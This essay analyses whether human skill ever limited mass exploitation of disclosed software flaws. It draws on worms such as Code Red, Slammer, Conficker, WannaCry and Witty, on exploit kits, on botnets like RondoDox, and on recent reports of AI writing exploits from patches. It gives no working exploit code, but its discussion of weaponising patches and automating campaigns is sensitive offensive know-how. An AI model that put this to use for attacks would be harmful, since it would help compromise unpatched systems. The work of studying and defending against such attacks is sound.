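# Whether skill was ever the bottleneck for mass exploitation of known software flaws

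## How a known flaw comes to be exploited across the internet

Mass exploitation is a cyberattack in which an attacker uses one way of breaking in against every vulnerable machine within reach, without choosing victims individually. The usual way in is an n-day, a software flaw that the maker has disclosed or fixed but that remains open on machines whose owners have not installed the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has published a fix. Zero-days draw more attention but are few. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking attackers, counted 90 that attackers used during 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). The same team counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws of all kinds in January 2026 alone, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

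Attackers were already exploiting known flaws in bulk in the 1990s, when a single incident could affect thousands of machines. AI systems that write code have revived the old question of how much such attacks ever depended on human skill. If a shortage of skilled people limited the attacks, AI should make them more common by supplying the skill, but otherwise it should change little.

### From disclosure to profit

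The history of one mail server flaw shows most of the course a known flaw takes. In 1997 the University of Washington distributed software for IMAP, a protocol for reading email held on a server. A flaw in the software's login step could let an outsider run code on the machine. On 2 March, David Sacerdote of Secure Networks described the flaw and supplied a fix in a message to Bugtraq, a public mailing list. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, traced what followed through the records of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of break-ins.

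Disclosure today is more orderly. The maker publishes an advisory, a public notice that the flaw exists, usually together with a patch, and the flaw receives a public identifier called a CVE. Researchers and the maker do this work, so attackers don't have to. Owners then need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw, and they tend to be too late. The computer scientist Craig Costello points out in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that a patch becomes public when it is released but protects a machine only after it is installed. In all three cases that Arbaugh and colleagues studied, a patch had been available for at least a month before the victims reported intrusions.

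Somebody then has to weaponise the flaw, which means turning knowledge of it into an exploit that works reliably on real targets. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. Sometimes a researcher has already published a proof of concept, which demonstrates that exploitation is possible but may work only on the researcher's test machine. Sometimes there is only the advisory and the patch, and the attacker compares the software before and after the fix. The changed lines tend to show where the fault is, but the attacker still has to work out how an outsider's request could reach those lines and how to get something more useful than a crash. Hindustan Times, in its November 2026 report on Google's findings, calls patch comparison slow, labour-intensive work. Before AI, it took expertise and patience, so it fell to security researchers, attack-tool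 developers, and programmers inside criminal groups and intelligence services, while everybody else could wait for one of them to publish an exploit.

The wait for a script varied widely. The first known script for the IMAP flaw appeared on 1 May 1997, sixty days after disclosure. A similar flaw in the same server became known in July 1998, and an anonymous poster released the technical details and a script together six days after the fix. For a flaw in BIND, the software that translates internet names into numerical addresses, attackers had automated the exploit after almost two months.

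A published exploit may also not work. PHP, a programming language behind many websites, received official patches for two flaws on 21 October 2026, and hundreds of proofs of concept that did not work then appeared online, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Defenders had to check each one, and presumably any attacker who hoped to use one did too.

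An attacker who has a working exploit needs a list of machines to use it on. In the IMAP case, intruders scanned blocks of several million hosts. Covering the whole internet was harder. As late as 2010, a survey of secure websites by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took three servers about three months. Another research team soon completed a full scan in 25 hours on 25 rented cloud servers, for about $300. Then *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) introduced a free program that could check every address in IPv4, the internet's older and still common numbering system, in under 45 minutes from a single ordinary machine. Virus Bulletin (2013) recalled an earlier estimate that a two-hour scan would be within the resources of a nation state, and remarked that any attacker could now do the same. Since 2013, an attacker has needed hardly any time or money to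 build the list.

Durumeric and colleagues tested their scanner on a set of flaws in software that lets home devices find one another. They wrote the necessary probe in about four hours. The scan, run thirteen days after the flaws were disclosed, took under two hours and found 3.4 million devices that were still vulnerable. They estimated that an attacker could have infected all of them in roughly the time the scan took. The estimate is for an attacker who already has a working exploit, so it excludes the time needed to develop one.

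Using the exploit against each system on the list mostly involves starting a program and letting it run. Before AI, people with very little training did this with tools that more capable programmers had written.

Attackers usually get a foothold, the ability to run commands on one server. To gain from it, they have to do more work, such as widening their access, stealing data or extorting the owner. In early 2026 several groups exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support products. Help Net Security reports that they went on to raise their privileges, copy data out and install malware, including cryptominers, which use a victim's processors to earn digital currency. Some of this work is easy to script. A server that Google's researchers found in 2026 held ready-made scripts for scouting a victim's network, trying password after password, and planting webshells (hidden back doors on a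 web server). Judging which of a company's systems matter, and getting past its defences to reach them, has traditionally taken time and an experienced intruder. India's cyber-security agency, in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times, says AI attack kits cut the interval from break-in to damage "from days to a few hours".

Follow-up is also where the attacker's work begins to grow with the number of victims. One scan finds ten thousand vulnerable servers and one exploit works on all of them, but the attacker then has to work through each company's network separately, unless they settle for doing the same simple thing to each.

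Profit depends on how the attacker uses the compromised machines, and at this stage contacts and patience matter more than programming. Cryptomining earns a little from every machine and needs almost no attention. Extortion can earn far more per victim, but it requires people who can negotiate and a way to move the money. Some intruders sell their access to others instead.

### What people mean by skill

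In arguments about these attacks, "skill" can refer to three abilities: writing an exploit, operating an exploit that somebody else wrote, and handling a compromised network. A person can have one without the others. Arbaugh and colleagues distinguished the first two. They wrote that exploiting a new flaw takes "moderate skill" at first, but that people with "little or no skill" can do it once somebody has scripted the exploit. They concluded that automation, more than disclosure alone, set off widespread intrusions.

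Their clearest example of people using an exploit without understanding it is phf, a directory look-up program that came with popular web servers. Its flaw became public on 5 February 1996, and the first known script to exploit it followed in June. The script only fetched the server's password file, although the flaw gave an intruder nearly complete control of the machine. Most of the intrusions that victims reported went no further, apparently because the people running the script did not know what else they could do.

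The phf case also casts doubt on the paper's broader conclusion. Reported intrusions stayed few until August 1996 and then climbed steeply, which looks like the effect of the script. Yet an ordinary web request was enough to exploit phf, so the difficulty of writing an exploit can hardly explain why so few intrusions were reported for six months. Perhaps few attackers had heard of the flaw, or few cared. A script can also only come after disclosure, and the data are thin because CERT/CC knew only of break-ins that victims chose to report.

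According to Hindustan Times, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation warned in November 2026 that ARTEX, a free AI attack kit, lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns against several targets at once. That warning is about operating tools and getting through networks, not about whether the same people could have obtained a working exploit for a new flaw without AI.

### A test for bottlenecks

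A step in an attack is a bottleneck if making it easier, with all else unchanged, would increase the harm done. The word is often used more loosely. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and calls a stage a bottleneck if it presents significant hurdles, judged by time, effort, knowledge and how well the work scales. This definition suits the paper's purpose of showing defenders where they might disrupt an attack. But a stage can be hard without being a bottleneck in the stricter sense, because an attacker who gets past it may be stuck at the next one.

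In a hypothetical case, a gang needs two weeks to write an exploit for a newly patched flaw. A one-hour scan lists 10,000 exposed servers, each belonging to a different organisation. The gang breaks into all of them at once and leaves itself a way back in, so later patching does not lock it out. It has enough staff to follow up on 20 victims a week.

| What changes | First break-ins after the patch | Victims followed up within a year |
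|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About two weeks | 1,000 |
| Writing the exploit takes one hour | About two hours | 1,040 |
| Follow-up capacity rises to 200 a week | About two weeks | 10,000 |

Cutting the time it takes to write the exploit from two weeks to an hour sharply cuts the time defenders have to install the patch, to an afternoon at most. But it gives the gang only 40 more victims in the year, a gain of 4 per cent. The gang already had a queue that would take it more than nine years to work through. Its bottleneck is follow-up, so raising that capacity tenfold multiplies the victims by ten, even if the exploit still takes two weeks to write.

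The result depends heavily on two assumptions, though. One is that every victim needs individual attention. If the gang instead used a script to install cryptominers on every server it could reach, and the number of vulnerable systems halved in 30 days, about 7,200 of the 10,000 servers would still be open after two weeks. The security company Qualys once measured that patching rate, but the figure comes from an old eWeek article and serves here only as a plausible rate. A gang that struck within hours would get nearly all 10,000, or some 38 per cent more machines. Writing time is then a real bottleneck, because the gang can exploit each server without waiting for someone to deal with it individually.

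The other assumption is that the gang can write the exploit at all. Suppose a gang has the same staff, who can handle 20 victims a week, but nobody who can write exploits and no published exploit to borrow. It gets no victims through this flaw. With a tool that writes the exploit in an hour, it gets 1,040 in the first year. Making the exploit easier to write gave one attacker 4 per cent more victims but accounts for all of this gang's victims, so the test has to be run for particular attackers before adding up the total.

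### Speed, breadth and depth

Attackers can be limited in speed (how soon attacks start), breadth (how many different flaws they use) or depth (what happens after they get in). Evidence about one of these limits is little help in judging the others.

Speed is the easiest to observe. The usual measure is time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first observed use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. For the BeyondTrust flaw, the interval was at most four days, and within a week six groups were using the flaw.

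Attackers have the most room to expand in the number of different flaws they exploit. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers saw attackers exploit 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, or about one in 431. This low figure is equally compatible with a shortage of people who can write exploits and with a lack of reasons to exploit more flaws. In the invented example, a writer who needs an hour instead of two weeks could produce dozens of exploits in the time one used to take. But many flaws are in software that few people run, or give an intruder nothing worth having, and attackers may ignore those however easy exploits become to write. The count also misses attacks that nobody noticed.

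Depth covers everything from the attacker's first foothold to their eventual gain. Thousands of shallow break-ins in which intruders just run a cryptominer may do less harm than a few in which they reach a company's backups and payroll, so the number of compromised machines can rise steeply without a similar rise in damage.

In its November 2026 summary, quoted by Help Net Security, Google said that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that speed and scale were new. That statement is compatible with three views of the role of skill. The first is that automation, from self-spreading worms to packaged exploit kits, had already made skill unnecessary for mass exploitation, so AI adds little. The second is that AI takes over steps that older automation left to skilled people, especially turning advisories, patches and proofs of concept into working exploits, and adapting those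 exploits to different systems. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) reports that Google's researchers think attackers may now find the first of these steps easier. The third view is that the supply of exploits seldom held attackers back, because the harm depended on how many victims they could follow up and make pay.

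## The view that automation had already made skill unnecessary

An exploit is software, so anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. Once someone has written one, it works as well on the hundred-thousandth machine as on the first, even for people who could not have written it. People who hold this view conclude that the number of victims depended on how many vulnerable machines attackers could reach, and therefore on whether owners patched, rather than on how many attackers were skilled. If so, an AI that writes exploits gives attackers more of them when they already had plenty.

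Worms provide the strongest numerical evidence for this argument. A worm is a program that breaks into a machine, copies itself there and attacks further machines without anyone directing it. The version of the Code Red worm that spread in 2001 was released 31 days after the flaw it used was disclosed, and it infected 359,000 machines. Even if its author worked day and night for all 31 days, that is about seven and a half seconds of skilled labour per machine. An intruder breaking into the same machines by hand, at ten minutes each, would have needed almost seven years without a break.

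### Four worms and their exploits

In each of the four cases below, owners had more than three weeks to install the patch before the worm arrived.

| Worm | Patch | Worm released | Where the exploit came from | Machines infected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 2001 | 12 July 2001, corrected version 19 July | Unknown author, after a security company disclosed the flaw | More than 359,000 | Under 14 hours |
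| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | Adapted from code that the flaw's discoverer had published | At least 75,000 | Ten minutes for 90 per cent of vulnerable machines |
| Conficker | 23 October 2008 | Late November 2008 | Partly borrowed from Metasploit, a free attack toolkit | Millions, by the usual estimates | Months |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | The US National Security Agency, through a leak | More than 200,000, by the usual estimates | Days |

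Code Red's first version hardly spread because its author had made a mistake in the code that picked addresses to attack. Every copy worked through the same list and mostly probed machines that earlier copies had already tried. A week later a second version appeared, almost identical except that each copy drew up its own list. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports that this version infected over 2,000 machines a minute at its peak, as measured by CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego that studies internet traffic. On 4 August a separate worm, CodeRedII, began to exploit the same flaw. It shared almost no code with Code Red and left a back door that gave outsiders full control of the machine.

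Slammer attacked SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, and spread about a hundred times faster than Code Red. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the whole worm fitted into one small packet, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. In the early minutes each infected machine sent about 4,000 copies a second to random addresses. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among some 4.3 billion addresses, one copy in about 57,000 found a victim. Each infected machine therefore infected another every 14 seconds, whereas Code Red infections had taken 37 minutes to double.

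That calculation depends very little on the talent of Slammer's author. The flaw happened to be exploitable with a single packet, and the victims' machines supplied the bandwidth. Moore and colleagues rated the author's programming "decent, but not remarkable", because much of the code came from a published exploit and the rest contained three minor mistakes. Slammer carried no destructive program, but its traffic caused flight cancellations and knocked out cash machines.

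David Litchfield, the British researcher who had found the flaw, wrote the published exploit. He had presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2002, soon after Microsoft released the patch. In *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post*, Litchfield (2003) confirmed that the worm's author had used his code as a template. But he thought the worm's author clearly knew how to write such exploits and had saved only about 20 minutes by copying. Years later, in *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Litchfield recalled telling the conference that the next big worm could use the flaw. He guessed, partly from test break-ins, that nine in ten SQL Servers were still unpatched when the worm appeared.

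A patch, a public warning and working exploit code had been available for nearly six months before anybody released a worm. A shortage of skill can't explain that delay, because the flaw was easy to exploit and anyone who found it hard could use the existing code.

*Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) notes that Microsoft warned that the flaw behind Conficker might support a worm. The first malicious programs to use the flaw, in early November 2008, had limited success, according to Symantec's *The Downadup Codex*. Conficker did better a few weeks later, partly because its creators borrowed from Metasploit, whose developers had been working on a more reliable exploit. *Blast from the past*, by the Microsoft researchers Dimakiling, Tan Seng and Wu, describes the exploit turning up in several families of malware, from simple trojans used against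 chosen targets to worms that infected entire networks.

The people who wrote WannaCry relied on other people's skill most of all. They attached rather careless ransomware to EternalBlue, an exploit so good that few organisations could have produced it. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue for its own use. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft's patch, and WannaCry followed four weeks later. A researcher stopped the first wave by registering an internet address that the program checked before it ran. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

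### Exploits as products

Worm authors still had to program, but packaged tools let people who couldn't program use the same exploits. Security testers and intruders both use Metasploit, which the researcher H D Moore started in 2003. Its exploits come as modules, each containing the code that triggers one flaw, a list of the software versions on which its author has made it work, and the settings each version needs. The user chooses a module, enters the target's address and selects a payload, the program that will run on the machine after the break-in. The module's author has already done most of the work that takes expertise, from understanding the flaw to making the exploit reliable.

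The user still has to recognise what software the target runs and whether the module covers that version, because a wrong guess may just crash the program. They may also have to find a payload that can connect out through the victim's firewall. If the exploit works, they get a command line on the victim's machine and, like the people who ran the phf script, may not know what to do next.

Somebody who can program can also take a module apart and reuse pieces of it. When a subscriber to Metasploit's mailing list asked whether worms were now using the toolkit, H D Moore (2009), in *Conficker Worm using Metasploit payload to spread*, answered that Conficker's authors had copied only a few pieces. These were a not very reliable way to tell older Windows updates from newer ones, some memory addresses, and a routine for switching off one of Windows's protections. Most of the worm's code, he wrote,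 was "completely unrelated". The copied pieces still saved much dull work, because the right addresses differ between editions of Windows, and Conficker could attack 51 editions, counting every language and service pack separately.

Exploit kits went further by renting out exploits as a service. Blackhole appeared in 2010 and Angler in 2013. A kit's operators kept it supplied with exploits, and customers paid for access by the day or month. Customers had to bring in visitors, usually by hacking ordinary websites or buying advertisements that redirected people to the kit. The kit then checked each visitor's browser and plug-ins for a version with a known flaw, ran the matching exploit and installed whatever malware the customer had supplied. Customers didn't have to know which flaw the kit had exploited.

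An exploit kit typically carried about a dozen exploits, mostly for Java, Flash and Adobe's PDF reader. These were enough because nearly everybody had the same few plug-ins and many people left them out of date. The fact that a dozen exploits could serve all of a kit's criminal customers is about the strongest evidence there is for the first view.

Blackhole's decline fits the view less well. Russian police arrested its author, known as Paunch, in October 2013. The updates stopped, and the kit soon lost its value because its exploits worked on fewer machines as people patched. Its customers moved to other kits, including Angler, rather than writing their own exploits. The trade could survive the loss of one supplier, but it still needed someone skilled to keep producing exploits.

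### From Mirai to RondoDox

A botnet is a network of hacked machines under one operator's control. Mirai, a botnet of cameras and video recorders, knocked large websites offline in 2016 and often appears in lists of mass exploitation. The original version logged in to devices with factory passwords that owners had never changed, trying them from a list of about sixty. It is evidence of how far simple automation can go when owners keep the default passwords, but it didn't exploit a software flaw in those devices. Its creators published the source code that autumn, and other people built versions that added exploits for known flaws in routers and cameras. Only those later versions are evidence about the exploitation of known flaws.

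Botnets of this kind now collect exploits in bulk. TrendAI's *The Industrialization of Botnets*, which draws on 2025 data from a part of the security company Trend Micro, describes two that work very differently. One, RondoDox, carries more than 80 exploits for devices from over 30 manufacturers. Its operators rent out the hacked devices to people who want to knock a website offline. The botnet fires many exploits at one address, without first identifying the device, in case any of them works.

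RedTail targets corporate equipment, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways from Palo Alto Networks and Ivanti. It installs a cryptominer and often leaves a back door for later access. It also removes rival malware that would compete for the processor. TrendAI links RedTail to Lazarus, a North Korean state group, but later acknowledges that the attribution is speculative.

The operators of both botnets work quickly. RedTail's operators added one Palo Alto flaw to their scanner within hours after the first proof of concept appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. RondoDox's operators watch the US government's public database of flaws and study demonstrations at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, to find flaws they can use. TrendAI concludes that "the primary threat from attackers is not technical skill, but their speed".

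The figures behind that sentence need some care. TrendAI gives the average time from a flaw's publication to a botnet's use of it as 72 hours in one place and "just hours" in another, and it lists 90 exploits for RondoDox in a table but "more than 80" in the text. The text dates RondoDox's use of one router flaw to within days of the flaw's entry in the database, while a table dates it to before the entry. TrendAI also sells protection against the attacks it describes. Still, it is hard to dismiss the general picture that a few operators run large collections of exploits against everything they can reach, and TrendAI does not attribute any of this to AI.

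A large share of the exploitation that TrendAI observed targeted flaws disclosed between 2016 and 2022. RondoDox and a third botnet, a hybrid of two older ones called Mozi and AndroxGh0st, still get into web servers through a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a tool for testing website code. Exploits for flaws of that age have been free for years. If attackers can still take over machines with them, they have little reason to wait for a tool that writes new exploits faster.

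### The view applied to recent attacks

Douglas McKee, who directs vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, the company that owns Metasploit, applies this reasoning to a series of break-ins at organisations using Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. News reports had called the attacks AI-enabled. In SC Media's *When are attacks truly driven by AI?*, he writes that Rapid7's investigations found plenty of automation but "no evidence that these campaigns are AI-driven", and that attackers "do not need AI to succeed". The attackers' programs scanned, checked for a condition, exploited the machine if the condition held, collected data and moved on. He puts WannaCry and Mirai in the same tradition, and finds the FortiGate attacks merely better organised, with several steps chained together and fewer errors.

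McKee makes this argument out of concern that companies that think they face an intelligent opponent may spend their money on analysing behaviour when they should be patching faster and taking equipment off the open internet. That advice holds whether or not McKee is right about AI.

However, his classification can't settle the question of skill. He calls an attack "AI-enabled" only if an AI system decides what to do next while the attack is running. He accepts that attackers may have used AI to help write the scripts, but still counts the result as traditional automation because the scripts follow fixed steps once launched. This is a reasonable way to describe how an attack behaves, but it would also count an attack as traditional automation if the attacker could not have written the exploit without AI. The strongest claim made for AI is that it does this kind of preparatory work, which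 nobody could see by watching the attack run.

Klaas Meinke, head of AI at the security company Hadrian, accepts the history but draws a different conclusion. In SC Media's *AI didn't reinvent hacking, but tools like CyberStrikeAI sure changed it*, he compares CyberStrikeAI, a free kit that appeared in November 2025, with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two testing tools that intruders adopted. The kit bundles more than 100 existing attack tools. He says the new part is an AI layer that runs them in the right order, which used to take real technical knowledge. Researchers counted at least 21 internet addresses running the kit over five weeks in early 2026, which shows that attackers were trying it but is hardly evidence of mass adoption. He also reports a successful attack on FortiGate equipment that involved the kit. It is unclear whether McKee's team investigated that attack, so the two men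 may not disagree about the facts.

### Where copying stops

Somebody capable wrote the exploit in every one of these cases. People who hold the first view can accept this, because one exploit writer per flaw is enough, but their argument is then about the number of victims per exploit. The total number of break-ins is roughly the number of flaws that somebody weaponises multiplied by the number of machines each exploit reaches. Automation raised the number of machines per exploit to the size of the vulnerable population decades ago, but the number of weaponised flaws still depended on how much time capable people had and what they chose to do with it.

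RondoDox's 80 or 90 exploits are far more than the dozen in an exploit kit, but very few compared with the more than 40,000 flaws disclosed in 2024 alone. The reason could be a shortage of exploit writers or a shortage of flaws worth exploiting, as with the small share of flaws that attackers exploit overall. The heavy use of old flaws gives some support to the second explanation.

Skill also affected how far the copies spread. The first version of Code Red failed because of one mistake, and the programs that exploited Conficker's flaw before it did spread poorly. A better-made Code Red appeared a week later, and Conficker, also better made than its predecessors, followed them after a few weeks. It is more accurate to say that mass exploitation needed modest skill in a few places than that it needed none.

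Copying also works only when the targets are similar. Code Red attacked a single web server program and Slammer a single database engine. Where systems differ, an exploit that succeeds on one machine may crash the next. *Macro-Reliability In Win32 Exploits*, a 2007 conference paper on attacking large numbers of Windows machines, lists what can vary: the version, service pack, patches, language and configuration of the software, the network in between, the protections installed on the target and, occasionally, the number of processors. Attackers rarely know all of this in advance and often know only a small part of it.

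Conficker dealt with the problem by carrying the right values for many editions of Windows, most likely taken from Metasploit. This works only for variants that somebody has already listed. WithSecure's *Hello MS08-067, My Old Friend* notes that every public exploit for the flaw Conficker exploited covered only the 32-bit editions released before Windows Vista. The flaw also affected 64-bit machines, but anyone who wanted to attack those had to develop their own exploit.

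RondoDox's operators handled variety more crudely, by trying everything. That suits home routers, since every unit of a model ships with the same software and nobody minds a failed attempt. It probably suits business servers less well, because their owners configure them differently and sometimes notice a burst of failed attacks. So older automation could cope with variety when there were few enough variants to list or when failed attempts didn't matter much. The claim that skill had become unnecessary is much weaker outside those conditions.

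### Witty: too hard, or not worth doing?

The Witty worm, which predates the AI era, followed the disclosure of a flaw nearly as quickly as any attack since. On 8 March 2004 the security company eEye found the flaw in firewall products made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). ISS released a corrected version the next day, and the two companies announced the flaw on 18 March. Witty began to spread on the evening of 19 March. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, called this the shortest known interval between a disclosure and a worm. Earlier worms had appeared several weeks after disclosure.

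Witty infected most of the vulnerable machines within about 45 minutes and gradually overwrote their hard disks. Shannon and Moore estimated that there were at most 12,000 of these machines. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post from the security company F-Secure, thought this too low, because the worm had disabled many machines before anyone could observe them and others were behind a second firewall. Even with a much higher figure, Witty would still be small compared with Slammer. The worm got in through security software that all of the victims had bought.

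One attacker could do this in 2004, yet it seldom happened, either because few people could weaponise a flaw in a day or two or because many could but had no reason to. Skill was a bottleneck for speed only if the first explanation is correct.

The experts who studied the Witty worm at the time seem to contradict each other on whether attackers still needed skill. Shannon and Moore concluded that a malicious person could now break into thousands of machines "with minimal skill". Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, concluded that the worm's author was an expert. The worm was tiny and had no significant bugs, which was unusual, and its destructive part did great damage to victims without slowing the spread. The author also launched it from about 110 machines at once, which researchers had discussed in theory but never seen on that scale.

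Much of that expertise was unnecessary. Weaver and Ellis describe the flaw as "relatively easy to exploit", and say that turning an exploit of this type into a fast worm takes only a little extra code. They calculate that Witty would have spread worldwide in under two hours even from a single starting point. The worm could infect only one version of one ISS component, so its author didn't have to make it work on different targets. The author's skill shows mainly in how quickly the worm was written, and a less skilled programmer could probably have produced something nearly as harmful given more time.

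Even the speed may owe something to an early start. Weaver and Ellis went through five ways in which the author could have been ready by 19 March:

- The author might have found the flaw independently. But then it would have made more sense to strike before ISS released its fix.
- The author might have compared the old and new versions of the software after 9 March. The release notes didn't mention a security flaw, though, so nobody outside had a reason to look.
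- Somebody might have had advance notice, which would point to an insider or to a person who had broken into ISS's or eEye's communications.
- Most of the worm might have been written beforehand, waiting for a suitable flaw. An author with such a general-purpose worm would more likely have used it to take control of machines than to ruin them.
- Or the author simply worked fast, which they considered entirely plausible for somebody with the right knowledge.

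People later suspected an insider, reasoning that only somebody close to ISS would have known that a certain US military base and a university ran the vulnerable product. *Analysis of the Witty worm*, a message to a mailing list, called the allegation "gratuitous". Nobody has established which explanation is right, so Witty can't safely be counted as a case of someone turning an advisory into a working attack in a day; it may have taken eleven days or longer.

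The lack of profit better explains why Witty had so few imitators. The worm earned its author nothing and destroyed machines that a criminal could have used. The year before Witty, Moore and colleagues observed that attackers had tended to ignore software with fewer than about 20,000 vulnerable machines online, since a randomly scanning worm would rarely hit one. A noisy worm also prompts filtering, clean-up and police attention. Shannon and Moore pointed out that botnet operators could exploit any flaw a worm could, more quietly, and keep changing what the machines did afterwards. People who wanted to profit from a fast exploit therefore had good reason to avoid Witty's approach. Some may well have weaponised flaws just as quickly without anyone noticing, in which case such speed was less rare than it appeared.

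Slammer fits the same explanation, because working code existed for nearly six months before any worm used it. Once cryptomining and attacks for hire gave operators a steady income from hacked machines, some began adding exploits for new flaws within days or hours. On balance, fast mass exploitation in the worm years seems to have been rare more because it was seldom profitable than because few people could do it. The evidence is thin, consisting of two worms and a security vendor's data.

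Today's botnets are also fast partly because they rely on other people's work. RedTail's few hours are counted from when somebody else published a proof of concept. That interval measures how quickly an operator can adopt an exploit, which automation had already made easy. It leaves out the time spent producing the proof of concept, and all the flaws for which nobody published one.

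## The view that AI removes steps automation never covered

A botnet operator who waits for published exploits can attack only the flaws that other people choose to work on, and only after they finish. People who hold the second view expect AI to end this dependence. They accept that older programs could spread an exploit without skilled help, but point out that a skilled person had to fix the exploit whenever it stopped working.

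A botnet's exploit module shows where older automation ends. It contains a request to send, a reply to look for and commands to run if that reply arrives. If a server replies in any other way, the module moves on to the next address. The owner may have installed the patch, the server may run a different edition, or a firewall may have altered the request. The module doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a person has to look at the failures, work out the cause and write the next version.

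In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that AI can turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities". Defenders used to assume that they would have time to patch a flaw after it became known, and that attackers could not exploit it if nobody published the details. The three think neither assumption still holds, though they acknowledge that AI attacks may not develop as they fear.

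The view is easier to test as four separate claims, which its supporters tend to run together.

| Claim | What people had to do before | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| AI shortens the time from advisory to exploit | Study the patch, find the fault and build the exploit | Attacks start sooner after disclosure |
| AI makes exploits for flaws nobody bothered to weaponise | Choose the few flaws that deserved the work | Attackers use more distinct flaws |
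| AI adjusts an exploit when a target differs from the test machine | List the variants in advance or debug each failure | Exploits succeed more often on irregular targets |
| AI runs the routine of a campaign | Sort targets, diagnose failures and decide what to retry | Each campaign needs fewer people |

### From patch to exploit

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports an argument about speed that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, made in May 2026. He argued against the custom of giving a software maker up to 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder goes public. The custom assumes that nobody else has found the flaw, that any other finder will be slow, that the maker therefore has a head start, and that attackers will need days or weeks to turn the patch into an exploit.

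Only the last assumption concerns known flaws. Anand tested it on some security fixes for React, a popular framework for building websites. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes. He says this used to take experienced people days, but he didn't time himself without the model. The exploit could only make an application unavailable, which is much less serious than taking over a server, although Anand thought it could do more with further work. He has also spent over a decade in security, and his team reached the finals of the DEF CON hacking contest three times in a row, so his result shows what AI can do for an expert.

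Anand's most alarming example fits the older view at least as well. In late April 2026 a research team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that AI had helped them find. A 732-byte script could give an ordinary user full control of nearly any Linux machine. Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days, but they had a public exploit to copy, much as Slammer's author had.

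Murphy and Stone (2025) explain in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that advisories used to leave defenders some time because they contained enough detail for administrators to decide whether to patch, but seldom enough for attackers to break in. Many attacks therefore began only after a researcher had published a proof of concept. Murphy and Stone argue that AI can supply the missing details. One of them reports using Claude Sonnet 3.5 to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the published descriptions and the history of changes to the software's code.

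Botnet operators were already copying published proofs of concept within hours, so the claim about speed should be tested mainly on flaws that had none.

At least one earlier program could do some of this. Murphy and Stone cite a 2008 paper by Brumley and colleagues, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. The claim that AI removes steps automation never covered is safer if it is limited to tools that ordinary attackers could get and use on any given flaw.

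How much harm a faster exploit does depends on how soon owners patch. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Businesses that follow such a policy are safe if attackers need three weeks to write an exploit, but most are not if attackers need only an hour. Many of the other 68 per cent are probably exposed in both cases.

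Faster exploits therefore mainly hurt owners who patch fairly promptly, but Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned about "trailing-edge" organisations, which patch late and spend little on security. Two of their leading examples are WannaCry and the 2017 break-in at Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had overlooked one web application when it patched. Neither attacker needed to be quick, since WannaCry came two months after the patch and the Equifax attack began more than two months after the flaw was announced.

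### The three-week estimate

Murphy and Stone believe that attackers left many organisations alone because there were too few skilled people to attack them all. Part of their evidence is an estimate of how long it took to write an exploit before AI. The estimate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the US research institute RAND Corporation.

RAND obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that one private research group had worked on between 2002 and 2016. The median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, 71 per cent took 31 days or less, and a tenth took more than 90 days, with the slowest taking 955. Murphy and Stone round the typical time to three weeks and infer that the work demands a lot of skill and that few people can do it.

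Ablon and Bogart drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They called 22 days "relatively fast" and thought that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day exploit for almost any target. They wrote that most of the price came from the exploit's value and the lack of supply rather than from labour. Supply may be short because few people can do the work, so their finding doesn't refute Murphy and Stone. But the 22-day figure doesn't support one reading over the other.

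The estimate also differs slightly from the time needed to exploit a known flaw, because RAND began measuring after a researcher had already found an exploitable flaw. Someone working from a patch needs extra time to find the fault first, while a good proof of concept can let them skip much of the work. The research group was also unusually capable. In a conference talk with the same title as the study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon treats the group as a stand-in for a nation state and warns that the results apply only to similar data.

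Murphy and Stone also cite the ransomware gang Conti, which advertised jobs requiring considerable training. The adverts suggest that Conti could have attacked more victims with more staff, but they don't show that it was short of exploit writers.

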